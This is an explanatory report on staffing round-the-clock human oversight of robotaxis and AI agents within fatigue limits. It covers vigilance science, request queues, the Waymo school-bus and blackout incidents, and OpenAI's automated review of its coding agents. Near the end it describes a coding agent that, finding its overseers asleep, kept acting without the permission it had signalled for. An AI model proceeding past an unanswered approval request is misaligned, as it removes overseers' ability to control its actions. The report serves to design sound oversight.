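# Scheduling round-the-clock human oversight of automated and AI systems within the limits of fatigue

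## What round-the-clock oversight asks of people, and how fatigue limits it

Round-the-clock human oversight means keeping a person available at every hour to monitor an automated system, approve its actions, and intervene or stop it if necessary. Chemical plants, ports and hospitals have long needed such people, and now companies that run automated vehicles and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own) need them too. This is difficult because the people who oversee a continuously running system have to sleep.

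Suppose an overseer, the person assigned to this job, came on duty at 7 p.m. and the displays have shown normal operation ever since. At 4 a.m., a fault that turns up a few times a year appears as a small change in one reading, and no alarm sounds. *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* (Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues, 2016) reports on 60 petrochemical control room operators in Iran who worked such a shift, from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., for seven nights running. On a scale from 1 (very alert) to 9 (struggling to stay awake), their average rating of their own sleepiness rose from 1.7 at the start of the night to 4.5 at 3 a.m. and 5.2 at 5 a.m.

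If this is the overseer's first night shift after a break, they have probably been awake for much longer than nine hours. In *The Impact of Shift Work on Sleep, Alertness and Performance*, health-care workers had been awake for an average of 12.7 hours before their first night shift began. An overseer with the same pattern would have been awake for almost 22 hours when the fault appears.

### Three forms of cover

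How demanding oversight is depends on who has to notice the problem. In a **continuous watch**, the overseer looks at displays or logs and must notice problems without being alerted. Vessel traffic operators, who monitor shipping from the shore, work this way. *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* (Crestelo Moreno, Soto-López and colleagues, 2023) examines two Spanish centres where two operators share a night watch from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

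In a **request queue**, the system or an alarm raises a case and an awake person on duty answers it. Computer security analysts answer alerts from network-monitoring software, most of which are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. The overseer of an AI agent does similar work when the agent stops to ask permission before deleting a database.

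**On-call cover** relies on someone who may be asleep or elsewhere until the system pages them. They don't have to stay attentive through the night, but they may have to make a decision while still affected by sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking.

Real jobs mix these forms, sometimes unintentionally. An employer may describe a job as handling a request queue but also expect the worker to catch an agent that goes wrong without sending a request, which requires continuous watch.

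### Misses, false alarms and response time

An overseer can fail to act on a real problem (a miss) or act when there is no problem (a false alarm). An alert that the system raises when nothing is wrong is also a false alarm. Response time matters too, because an overseer can be right but late.

Misses alone are a misleading measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why with signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty. It separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell a fault from normal operation, from the criterion, meaning how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. If *H* is the share of real faults that the overseer reports and *F* is the share of normal readings that the overseer wrongly reports, then in the simplest version

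*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

In an invented example, an overseer early in the shift reports 90% of faults and wrongly reports 5% of normal readings, which gives a *d′* of about 2.9. Later the overseer reports only 75% of faults. If false reports have meanwhile dropped to about 1%, *d′* is still about 2.9, so the overseer can tell faults from normal readings as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If false reports have instead risen to about 15%, with the same number of misses, *d′* has fallen to 1.7 and the overseer has become worse at telling the two apart.

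People become more reluctant to report faults when faults are rare. If one reading in 1,000 is a real fault, the early-shift figures above give about 50 false reports and 0.9 correct ones per 1,000 readings, so fewer than one report in fifty is right. People have good reason to hold back when almost all reports are wrong and almost every reading is normal. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review evidence that much of the decline in detection over a watch comes from this kind of growing caution and from brief lapses of attention. The evidence for a true loss of sensitivity is less consistent.

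Monotony is the other part of the problem. Psychologists disagree about whether long monitoring exhausts people or bores them until their minds wander, and Hemmerich and colleagues found experiments that support each view. People have sometimes performed better under a moderate workload than under a heavy or light one, but that result doesn't always replicate. Changing the overseer's workload alone is therefore not a dependable fix.

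### Four sources of impairment

A schedule can change four things that make an overseer worse at the job: time on task, hours awake, lost sleep and the time of day.

**Time on task** is how long a person has been watching without a break. The vigilance decrement is the drop in detection, or the slowing of response, as someone keeps watching for rare events. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth simulated the work in a laboratory by having observers watch a clock hand move in regular steps around a blank background for two hours and report occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session.

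The half-hour figure varies with the task. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a harder task, in which people must spot images that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8, and performance drops within three minutes. The smooth curve is an average that few individuals follow. The decrement starts far too early for shift length alone to control it, though how long a watch should last before a break is a separate question.

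Most measurements of the other three sources come from the psychomotor vigilance task, a ten-minute test in which a person responds as fast as possible each time a stimulus appears. Rested people typically respond in about a quarter to a third of a second. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

**Hours awake** is the time since a person last slept. According to PSNet's *Fatigue, Sleep Deprivation, and Patient Safety* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety service, the drive to sleep becomes increasingly powerful after 12 to 16 hours awake. *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) separated the effect of hours awake from that of the time of day, using data from volunteers who lived without clocks or daylight on a "day" of 42.85 hours. The body clock cannot follow so long a cycle and keeps running at about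 24.2 hours, so over three weeks the volunteers reached each number of hours awake at many different points in their body's day and night. In the group with enough sleep (the equivalent of eight hours in bed per 24), the typical response was about 30% slower after 26 hours awake than after two.

**Lost sleep** builds up over days. *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reviews an experiment that gave healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights. After a week, the six-hour group averaged six lapses per test and the four-hour group almost eight. Lapses kept increasing as the short nights continued, while the eight-hour group showed no significant rise. Six hours is not extreme for a night worker, since the operators in Kazemi and colleagues' study reported sleeping 5.8 hours when on nights and 7.0 when on days.

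**The circadian low** is the period when the body clock makes people least alert, roughly 2 to 6 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps at night. The clock counteracts the growing drive to sleep during the day but stops doing so late at night (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005). Cohen and colleagues found the slowest responses at about 3 to 7 a.m. and the fastest at about 3 to 7 p.m. In the well-slept group, the difference between best and worst was 116 milliseconds on average, which is a lot when a normal response takes around 300.

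### How they combine

The four effects do not simply add up. Cohen and colleagues also studied nine people on the same long cycle who had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. The table gives the group's median response time in milliseconds, averaged over all times of day.

| Week of short sleep | After 2 hours awake | After 30 hours awake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 256 | 667 |
| 2 | 278 | 1,954 |
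| 3 | 291 | 2,013 |

Even in the third week, these people performed almost normally shortly after a ten-hour sleep. Their performance declined as they stayed awake, and it was worst late in the biological night. It held up well in the afternoon and early evening, so an employer who tested such a person at the start of a 7 p.m. shift might find nothing wrong.

Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness*, reanalysed data from the same 17 volunteers and compared the best conditions (recently awake, biological day) with the worst (20 to 28 hours awake, biological night). Average response time rose from 306 to 571 milliseconds in the well-slept group and from 297 to 2,614 in the short-sleeping group. The precise multiple means little because the groups were small and the 2,614 figure is an average of tests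 that varied enormously, but it is clear enough that long hours awake at night slowed people more when they were already short of sleep.

The danger of fatigue at 4 a.m. depends on how many nights in a row the overseer has worked. On the first night, the main problem is the long time awake. In *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, a simulation of night work, volunteers rated their alertness lowest on that night, at 39 out of 100 compared with 52 on later nights. On later nights, the overseer has usually slept more recently but has lost sleep several days in a row. The circadian low occurs every night. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, sleep loss also makes vigilance decline faster during a watch, so a watch length that works in the afternoon may be too long before dawn.

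### Why feeling alert is a poor guide

Asking overseers whether they are fit to continue is an obvious safeguard, but it has limited value. Bermudez and colleagues found that people's own alertness ratings predicted their performance better than any other single measure, but still only weakly. At least one lapse occurred in 56% of tests taken when alertness ratings were in the highest fifth, compared with 92% when they were in the lowest fifth. Ratings were least accurate during the biological night. They were especially misleading when people were chronically short of sleep but had woken only two to ten hours earlier. Many night workers are in this state during the first half of a shift.

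This is partly because people get used to being tired. When they sleep too little for several nights in a row, their ratings of their own sleepiness level off within days, but their performance keeps getting worse.

The wording of the question also matters. *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers* reports that shift workers' ratings of their own performance were not significantly related to their test results, but their ratings of sleepiness correlated with lapses at 0.85. It is therefore better to ask people how sleepy they are than whether they are doing all right, and to give more weight to an answer of "very sleepy" than to "I'm fine". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring behaviour as well, by tracking how a user's rate of accepting an AI agent's output changes with fatigue.

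### How far laboratory findings carry over

Laboratory volunteers press a button when a number appears, which is much simpler than reading an AI agent's log and working out whether the agent did what it reported. The volunteers also tend to be young and healthy, and they work in dim light without coffee. An overseer may have caffeine, colleagues and a strong reason to care about the result, but may also be 50 years old and have a long commute.

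Some evidence suggests that sleep loss will impair log-reading less than it impairs button-pressing. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found larger effects on sustained attention than on working memory and executive functions, which people use to hold and manipulate information. PSNet likewise reports that complex, interesting, rule-based work holds up better than rote checking, but that sleep loss does impair the thinking people need when a situation changes fast and they must keep revising a plan. Oversight of AI includes all of these kinds of work, from approving the two-hundredth routine request to investigating a strange failure.

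Researchers also disagree about whether the vigilance decrement is partly an artefact of the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that it comes from forcing people to keep watching something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance show similar declines in realistic conditions. They also cite a study of mammogram reading, where the stakes are high and readers' sensitivity did not fall over time. Watching an automated vehicle is close to the task in the driving studies. Reviewing an agent's work may be closer to reading mammograms, in which case time on task would matter less than the clock experiments suggest.

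Field results are also less consistent. The control room operators in Kazemi and colleagues' study made more attention errors after night shifts than after day shifts, but changes in their reaction times and working memory over a shift did not differ significantly between day and night. They took the tests before and after work in a quiet room away from their consoles, so the results don't show what they would have missed on the job at 4 a.m. The direction and timing of fatigue effects are more likely to hold for people overseeing AI than the size of those effects.

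*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how people review an AI agent's work, though it did not study fatigue. In the experiment, 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not obtain the evidence that would have revealed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the detection rate varied greatly. Overseers can miss defects this way at any hour, so a better roster will not fix the problem.

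## Deciding whether a person must watch, answer requests or be on call

A continuous watch depends on sustained attention, which sleep loss impairs more than it impairs reasoning. An employer should therefore require a continuous watch at night only if a request queue or on-call cover would be inadequate. The choice among the three depends on how fast harm develops, whether the system can detect its own problems, whether it can reach a safe state, and how long it can stay there. A **safe state** is a condition the system can reach and hold without human help, such as a parked vehicle or a paused agent.

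### A decision procedure

1. Estimate the time from the first visible sign of trouble to harm that nobody can undo. Call it *h*. If *h* is so long that staff will be back at work first, the system may need no night cover at all.
2. Find out whether the system reliably raises an alarm when something goes wrong. If it doesn't, a person has to notice, or a separate monitor has to raise the alarm. A separate monitor only helps with the faults it can recognise.
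3. Find out what the system does if nobody answers the alarm. If it carries on regardless, it has no safe state for this purpose.
4. Estimate how long the safe state stays safe. Call it *s*.

Then compare these times with how long a person needs. Let *r* be the time to understand the problem and make a command take effect. A watcher also needs time *n* to notice the problem, a request waits for time *w* in the queue, and an on-call person needs time *p* to wake up and reach a screen. The conditions are

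- continuous watch: *n* + *r* < *h*
- request queue: *w* + *r* < *s*
- on-call cover: *p* + *r* < *s*

If the system can raise an alarm but can't make itself safe, *h* replaces *s* in the last two conditions. All the human times should reflect slow performance on a bad night, not daytime averages, and *r* is longer for someone who has just woken up.

| What the answers show | Cover at night |
| --- | --- |
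| No lasting harm can occur before staff return | None, or on-call cover for surprises |
| The system detects its trouble and can stay safe for hours | On-call cover |
| The system detects its trouble, but an awake person must answer within minutes | Request queue |
| The system misses its own trouble, but a watcher could catch it in time | Continuous watch |
| Harm would arrive before any available person could act | No night operation |

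Some harm happens too fast for any overseer to prevent. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The vehicle braked by itself. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. The worker could not have prevented the collision. If a system can do its worst harm this quickly, protection has to be automatic, or the system has to wait for permission before it acts.

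### Two invented systems

Suppose a publisher's AI agent labels scanned archive pages overnight. It works on a copy of the archive, has no internet access, stops at a fixed spending limit and saves its progress after every page. At 1 a.m. it starts mislabelling pages and raises no alarm. Nobody needs to be awake for this, because nothing leaves the copy until an editor checks a sample at 9 a.m. The worst result is a wasted night, and the publisher can pause the agent for a week without losing anything.

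That answer depends on the restrictions as much as on the agent. If someone gives the agent permission to update the live archive, its mistakes will reach readers at 1 a.m., and the publisher must repeat the procedure.

Suppose another company's agent pays suppliers by instant transfer, and nobody can reverse a transfer once it clears. The agent sends a payment every 20 seconds, and each one clears in five. It can't distinguish a good forged invoice from a real one, so it raises no request. A person on continuous watch would have five seconds to spot and cancel the bad payment among the 1,440 sent in an eight-hour night, which nobody could do reliably even in the middle of the day.

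An agent that pays a company's invoices can hold a payment before sending it, and most invoices aren't due for days. The company should write a fixed rule that holds every payment above a certain amount and every payment to a new account, even when the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. If all the held payments can wait until 9 a.m., nobody has to be awake. If a few can't wait, someone awake has to answer those requests, and if the company can't provide anyone, it should switch off that type of payment overnight. Small payments to known suppliers continue unchecked, so the rule also determines how much the company could lose before morning.

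The procedure therefore works better when applied to individual actions than to whole systems. The same agent may need no human oversight to read files, a person to answer its requests to make urgent payments, and a ban on deleting backups at night.

### What the robotaxi companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven robotaxi and driverless truck companies about the remote workers who help their vehicles, and all seven described their arrangements in writing. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, the truck company, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) had replied by 26 March.

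The companies mostly describe request queues. According to Waymo's letter, its human agents don't monitor a vehicle or group of vehicles. When the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents. An agent answers in seconds, on average, and returns to the pool. The vehicle keeps driving itself in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

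Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent per 43 vehicles if the whole fleet is running. Nobody could watch 43 vehicles in traffic, so the arrangement only makes sense if the vehicles can detect when they need help and request it.

Tesla's operators also work from a queue, and its software determines which vehicle they connect to. As a last resort, they can drive a vehicle themselves at up to 10 mph. Zoox is less clear, writing in its letter that remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. If Zoox expects them to notice trouble without a request, they must watch continuously as well as answer requests.

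Five of the companies (Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) say that their vehicles can make themselves safe if the connection fails. For fatigue, it matters more what happens when the connection works but the person is inattentive, because a fallback triggered only by a lost signal would not start. Aurora's trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a specialist fails to respond for any reason. Motional's vehicles typically stop or slow to a very low speed before they ask for help, which also makes a slow answer less likely to cause harm.

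### Hours and fatigue measures

Four of the letters give working hours.

| Company | Hours | Breaks and fatigue measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating four days on, three off with three on, four off | Lunch and other breaks away from the workstation; fatigue training, fatigue leave and reporting without retaliation |
| Waymo | Nine-hour shifts, for example 5 a.m.–2 p.m., 1–10 p.m. or 9 p.m.–6 a.m. | Agents can log out when tired; a wellness programme assesses cognitive overload |
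| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days running | Two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; software detects inattention |
| May Mobility | Just under seven hours of active work, all between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m. | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch; a questionnaire and a manager's assessment before each shift |

May Mobility has the most specific break rule and the easiest hours. Aurora has the hardest hours, because its 12-hour night shift spans the whole circadian low. Its letter also omits the length and frequency of breaks. Waymo's 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift also spans the circadian low if those are local times, which its letter doesn't specify. Half of its agents work in the Philippines, where much of the American night falls in the daytime. Tesla's letter gives no clock times, so it doesn't show who covers 4 a.m.

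Motional's letter gives neither hours nor fatigue measures. Nuro describes a fatigue programme in general terms, covering policy, risk management and "assurance", but gives no hours. Zoox mentions regular breaks, lunch periods and supervisors who monitor performance in real time.

Most of the concrete measures rely on people to say they are tired, and self-reports are least accurate during the biological night. May Mobility asks its staff before each shift whether they are well rested and ready to perform. Asking is better than nothing, but a yes-or-no question encourages people to say yes, whereas a manager's judgement at least adds a second opinion.

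The consequences of reporting fatigue matter too. Aurora promises not to retaliate, and May Mobility calls its measures non-disciplinary. Tesla doesn't require operators to continue if they report fatigue, but according to its letter, it immediately removes operators who are drowsy on the job from duty and may dismiss them. That policy gives an operator who starts to nod off at 4 a.m. a reason not to report it.

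All of these are the companies' descriptions of their own written policies, and practice may differ, for example on a night when two people call in sick. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, no one outside the companies can judge the workload. Seventy people could be plenty or far too few, depending on how many requests arrive in the busiest hour.

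### When stopping is not safe enough

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

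The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes a more severe disruption, in which more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

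Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one vehicle that can't resolve a situation by itself, and its passengers may be safe. But the stopped vehicle can block an ambulance behind it, and the problem grows when hundreds of vehicles stop at once.

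Suppose 70 agents were on duty that day, all able to handle these requests, and each answer took 20 seconds. Answering one request from each of 1,500 vehicles would take about seven minutes, and a vehicle might need another answer at the next intersection. In the procedure's terms, *w* went from seconds to many minutes just as *s* became shorter, because the streets were filling up. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who help one vehicle at a time may struggle to work out which to free first.

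An employer should therefore estimate *s* and *w* for the case where every system requests help at the same time. AI agents can produce the same pattern. If 200 of them depend on one database and it fails at 3 a.m., they may all pause and send requests within a minute to one person who had nothing to do until then. As a partial solution, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, transfer work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

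### When the human gives the wrong answer

The companies also say that remote staff cannot make a vehicle do something unsafe, because the software checks their advice and can reject it. A case in Austin, Texas, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts against this. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle prompted an agent in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the vehicle then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

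The vehicle was already in a safe state when it sent its request, and it could have waited about a minute for the bus to move on. It moved because of the human agent's answer. A fallback for unanswered requests gives no protection in this case, because the agent did respond.

Software can reject some bad advice. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the vehicle's own sensors can detect the obstruction. In Austin the vehicle asked the agent about a fact its software was unsure of, so it had much less to check the answer against. Markey's office reasonably cites the case as grounds to doubt the companies' assurances. The case shows that the check can fail, though not how often such errors happen.

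Nothing so far connects the error to fatigue. NTSB's preliminary account doesn't mention fatigue or the agent's shift or sleep, and the investigators have not determined a probable cause. It was 8:55 a.m. in Michigan, well outside the usual circadian low. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Waymo puts the typical one-way delay from its US centres at 150 milliseconds and the bus still had its stop arms out when the vehicle moved. People can also make mistakes around school buses, and five other vehicles passed this one during the same stop.

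Earlier incidents had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains that Waymo's vehicles sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The report attributes the fault to a software release from August 2025 and lists 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. It doesn't mention a remote agent. A request queue offers little protection against this kind of fault, because nothing triggers a request once the software has settled on a wrong answer. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing why its vehicles were passing school buses more often.

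Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the school-bus violations continued. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 of its vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

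The Austin case suggests adding a step to the procedure, in which the designer asks what happens if a request is answered wrongly, as well as what happens if it goes unanswered. Waiting behind a bus delays the vehicle by a minute, but wrongly driving past could kill a child. The human agent should therefore need strong evidence before answering "No", and the vehicle should stay put if its own cameras still show flashing lights. The same problem arises when an AI agent asks whether a database is safe to delete. Waiting is harmless, and the data is permanently lost only if the overseer wrongly says "yes", which someone working at 4 a.m. may do to clear the queue.

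### What OpenAI says about its own agents

Some AI developers have started to automate the answers to approval requests that people used to handle. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, and needs approval for commands that go beyond it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them, because of lack of expertise, "reviewer fatigue" or both. It says that others avoid the requests, and that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command starting with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

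OpenAI also argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for a person. Its automated check, Auto-review, lets Codex do more without human intervention while still blocking many actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm. This is still a request queue, but many of the requests are answered by software, which doesn't get tired overnight but can still make mistakes.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also uses a model to review what its internal coding agents have done within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The system then alerts staff to suspicious cases. If an agent works from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. and does something damaging at 1:10, the alert could arrive as late as 5:30. That is soon enough if staff can undo the damage, but too late to prevent a deletion or a leak. The 30 minutes also don't include the time until someone awake sees the alert, which an employer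 would need to know to decide on night cover. OpenAI describes what triggers a review but doesn't say how many reviewers are awake.

Long-running agents make this choice harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring that covers an entire task and gave users more visibility and control, though users can exercise that control at night only if they are awake.

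A reported example from inside the company shows how little human cover an agent may have at night. Every, a technology publication, reports that a researcher's coding agent posted a message in the middle of the night about a failed data export. The researcher and the on-call engineer were both asleep. The agent already had access to the tools and internal systems it needed, so it kept working on the problem and had the data ready by morning. This turned out well, and an export that somebody can rerun is a reasonable job to leave unattended. But the message did not work as a request for permission, because the agent carried on without an answer, whereas Aurora's truck would have pulled over.

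## Moving risky operations into hours when overseers are alert

If an AI agent holds its riskiest payments until 9 a.m., nobody has to make a difficult decision about them at 4 a.m. Many other risky jobs can also wait. Rescheduling them is usually an employer's cheapest way to manage fatigue, because the same people make the same decisions a few hours later. *Managing shiftwork* (2006), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends avoiding demanding, dangerous or safety-critical work at night, in the early morning and towards the end of long shifts, where possible.

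### Choosing what waits

1. List the operations that nobody can undo, or that often need a person to step in. For an AI agent, these might include deleting records and emailing customers.
2. Write down the latest time each one could start without causing harm. "Can wait" is too vague, because a job that can wait until morning may not be able to wait until Monday.
3. Set the hours in which each may start, counting back from the end of the staffed day. If problems usually appear within three hours and take two to fix, an office that closes at 5 p.m. shouldn't start the job after noon.

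Software should enforce these hours, since someone who wants to finish a job will be tempted to start it at 6 p.m. Sometimes a small change makes it unnecessary to restrict an operation's hours. For example, an agent can run all night if it moves files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them.

### Injuries by time of day

The case for delaying risky operations depends on how much worse people perform at night in real jobs. Folkard, Lombardi and Tucker (2005), in *Shiftwork*, reviewed studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found that risk was lowest on morning shifts, higher on afternoon shifts and highest on night shifts. Risk also rose over successive shifts, especially night shifts, and as shifts ran beyond eight hours. But these trends don't fully match the daily rhythm of sleepiness, so the body clock is probably not the whole explanation.

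Injury rates on different shifts are hard to compare because the workers and their tasks may differ. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* avoids the first problem by comparing injured hospital employees with themselves at other times. The odds of injury were no higher on night shifts, but hospital staff may do fewer hazardous tasks at night, which would hide an effect of tiredness. The odds were 23% higher on shifts of 12 hours or more, and 33% higher on a shift that followed a night shift. Moving a risky job to 9 a.m. may therefore gain little if the person doing it worked the night before.

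### Surgery and anaesthesia

Surgery offers a better test, because hospitals operate at all hours and record deaths. Patient Safety Solutions' *Night-Time Surgery* (2020) summarises a study by Althoff and colleagues of more than 300,000 non-cardiac surgery patients. *Nonelective surgery at night and in-hospital mortality* covers 11,290 urgent operations in European hospitals, and *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors* covers gallbladder removals. *After-hours hip fracture surgery* (Boutera, Dybvik and colleagues, 2026) analyses 98,607 operations from Norway's national register.

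| Operations | Night compared with day | After adjustment or matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cardiac surgery | 3.4% died within 30 days, against 0.9% | 26% higher odds of death |
| Urgent surgery in Europe | 62% higher odds of death in hospital | 20% higher, not statistically significant |
| Gallbladder removal | 12% had complications, against 6.1% | No difference |
| Hip fracture repair | 7.8% died within 30 days, against 9.6% | 9% lower risk of death |

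In the first row, the unadjusted odds of death were almost four times as high at night, but adjustment reduced the difference to 26%. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect which patients have surgery at night. The hip fracture study probably has the opposite bias. Its night patients were somewhat healthier, and Boutera and colleagues think this explains why fewer of them died.

Among non-emergency patients in Althoff and colleagues' study, the adjusted odds of death were 35% higher at night, so sicker patients don't fully explain the higher risk. Patient Safety Solutions also cites *Time of day is associated with postoperative morbidity* (2008), a study of 144,740 non-emergency operations in US veterans' hospitals, as evidence that complications are more common after hours.

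None of this evidence isolates the effect of the circadian low. Althoff and colleagues counted operations that began between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. as night surgery, which includes the early evening, when the body clock still supports alertness. In the Norwegian study, night began at 10 p.m., but 65% of the night operations took place before midnight.

Staffing also changes after hours. Junior doctors carried out 77% of the night-time gallbladder removals. Patient Safety Solutions points out that on-call surgical teams have often already worked a full day, may not be used to working together, and have less support from laboratories and recovery units. In Althoff and colleagues' study, anaesthetists handed patients over to a colleague in 22.6% of night operations, compared with 8.8% by day, although these handovers explained only about 4% of the extra complications.

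A study of anaesthesia gives a clearer example of a time-of-day pattern that the body clock probably did not cause. In *Time of day effects on the incidence of anesthetic adverse events*, Wright, Phillips-Bute and colleagues (2006) grouped recorded problems by the hour when care began. *Association Between the Time of Surgery and the Incidence of Postoperative Nausea-Vomiting* reports that they estimated the probability of events such as pain and nausea at 1% for a 9 a.m. start and 4.2% for a 4 p.m. start. Yet 4 p.m. falls within the hours when Cohen and colleagues' volunteers responded fastest. Duke Health reports that administrative delays also increased in the late afternoon, with doctors running late and patients waiting for test results.

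An employer doesn't need to know how much thin staffing, long hours awake and the body clock each worsen results at night, because moving a job to mid-morning avoids all three. The first two are good reasons to avoid the night even if the body clock has no effect. Case difficulty does need to be separated out, because a hard case is just as hard at 10 a.m. After accounting for it, the surgical studies suggest that results at night are somewhere between no worse and about a third worse. Approving an agent's requests is more monotonous than surgery and could suffer more at night, but these studies don't show how much more.

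### Release windows and change freezes

Software companies already restrict the hours for risky changes. A release window is a set of hours in which a new version of a program may go live, and a change freeze bans changes for a longer period, such as a public holiday. Amazon's cloud-computing business excludes nights, weekends and office holidays from its release windows because on-call engineers take longer to respond then (AWS, 2021). Many of its teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons, since some faults take hours to appear. The stated reason for these limits is slow response, but they also help avoid poor judgement.

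Windows are only part of the protection, because nobody actively watches most AWS releases. A new version first handles at most about 10% of a region's requests. If errors jump, the system restores the old version automatically, often before the engineer starts work on the problem. The release then typically waits at least 12 hours after reaching its first region before it goes further, so one that starts in the morning is still in this waiting period that night. The window matters mainly when the automatic reversal isn't enough and someone has to make repairs by hand.

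Some engineers argue that small, frequent releases are safer, and that closed windows make them harder to do. Changes pile up while a window is closed, so the next release has more that could go wrong, and the cause of a failure is harder to find. AWS accepts that very narrow windows have this effect, but it also releases changes several times a day, which shows that daytime windows and small releases are compatible. The objection is much stronger against a two-week freeze that ends with everyone releasing their work on the same morning.

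Others prefer the night because fewer people are using the service. This makes sense for maintenance that has to take a service offline, but less so for an ordinary release, because a fault that few users encounter at 2 a.m. may go unnoticed until traffic picks up. A solutions architect at AWS describes a startup whose developers stayed late to release outside business hours, expecting little effect on users, and found over time that this wasn't foolproof.

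Feature flags, which turn a function on or off without a new release, sometimes let a company install code in a quiet hour and turn the function on at 10 a.m., when someone is there to turn it off if necessary. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists them among its methods.

### Holding an agent's actions until morning

The equivalent rule for an AI agent queues irreversible actions until the day staff are on duty and lets reversible work continue. The agent can fully prepare a queued action, for example by drafting an email, and then move on to another task. It should avoid spending hours on work that depends on an action the reviewer may reject.

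Held actions also go out of date. Suppose an agent decides at 11 p.m. to delete an account that nobody has used for a year, and the owner logs in at 8 a.m. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation at 9 would approve a deletion that is no longer justified. The agent should recheck the facts just before acting and ask for a new decision if they have changed. If nobody reviews an action in time, it should expire.

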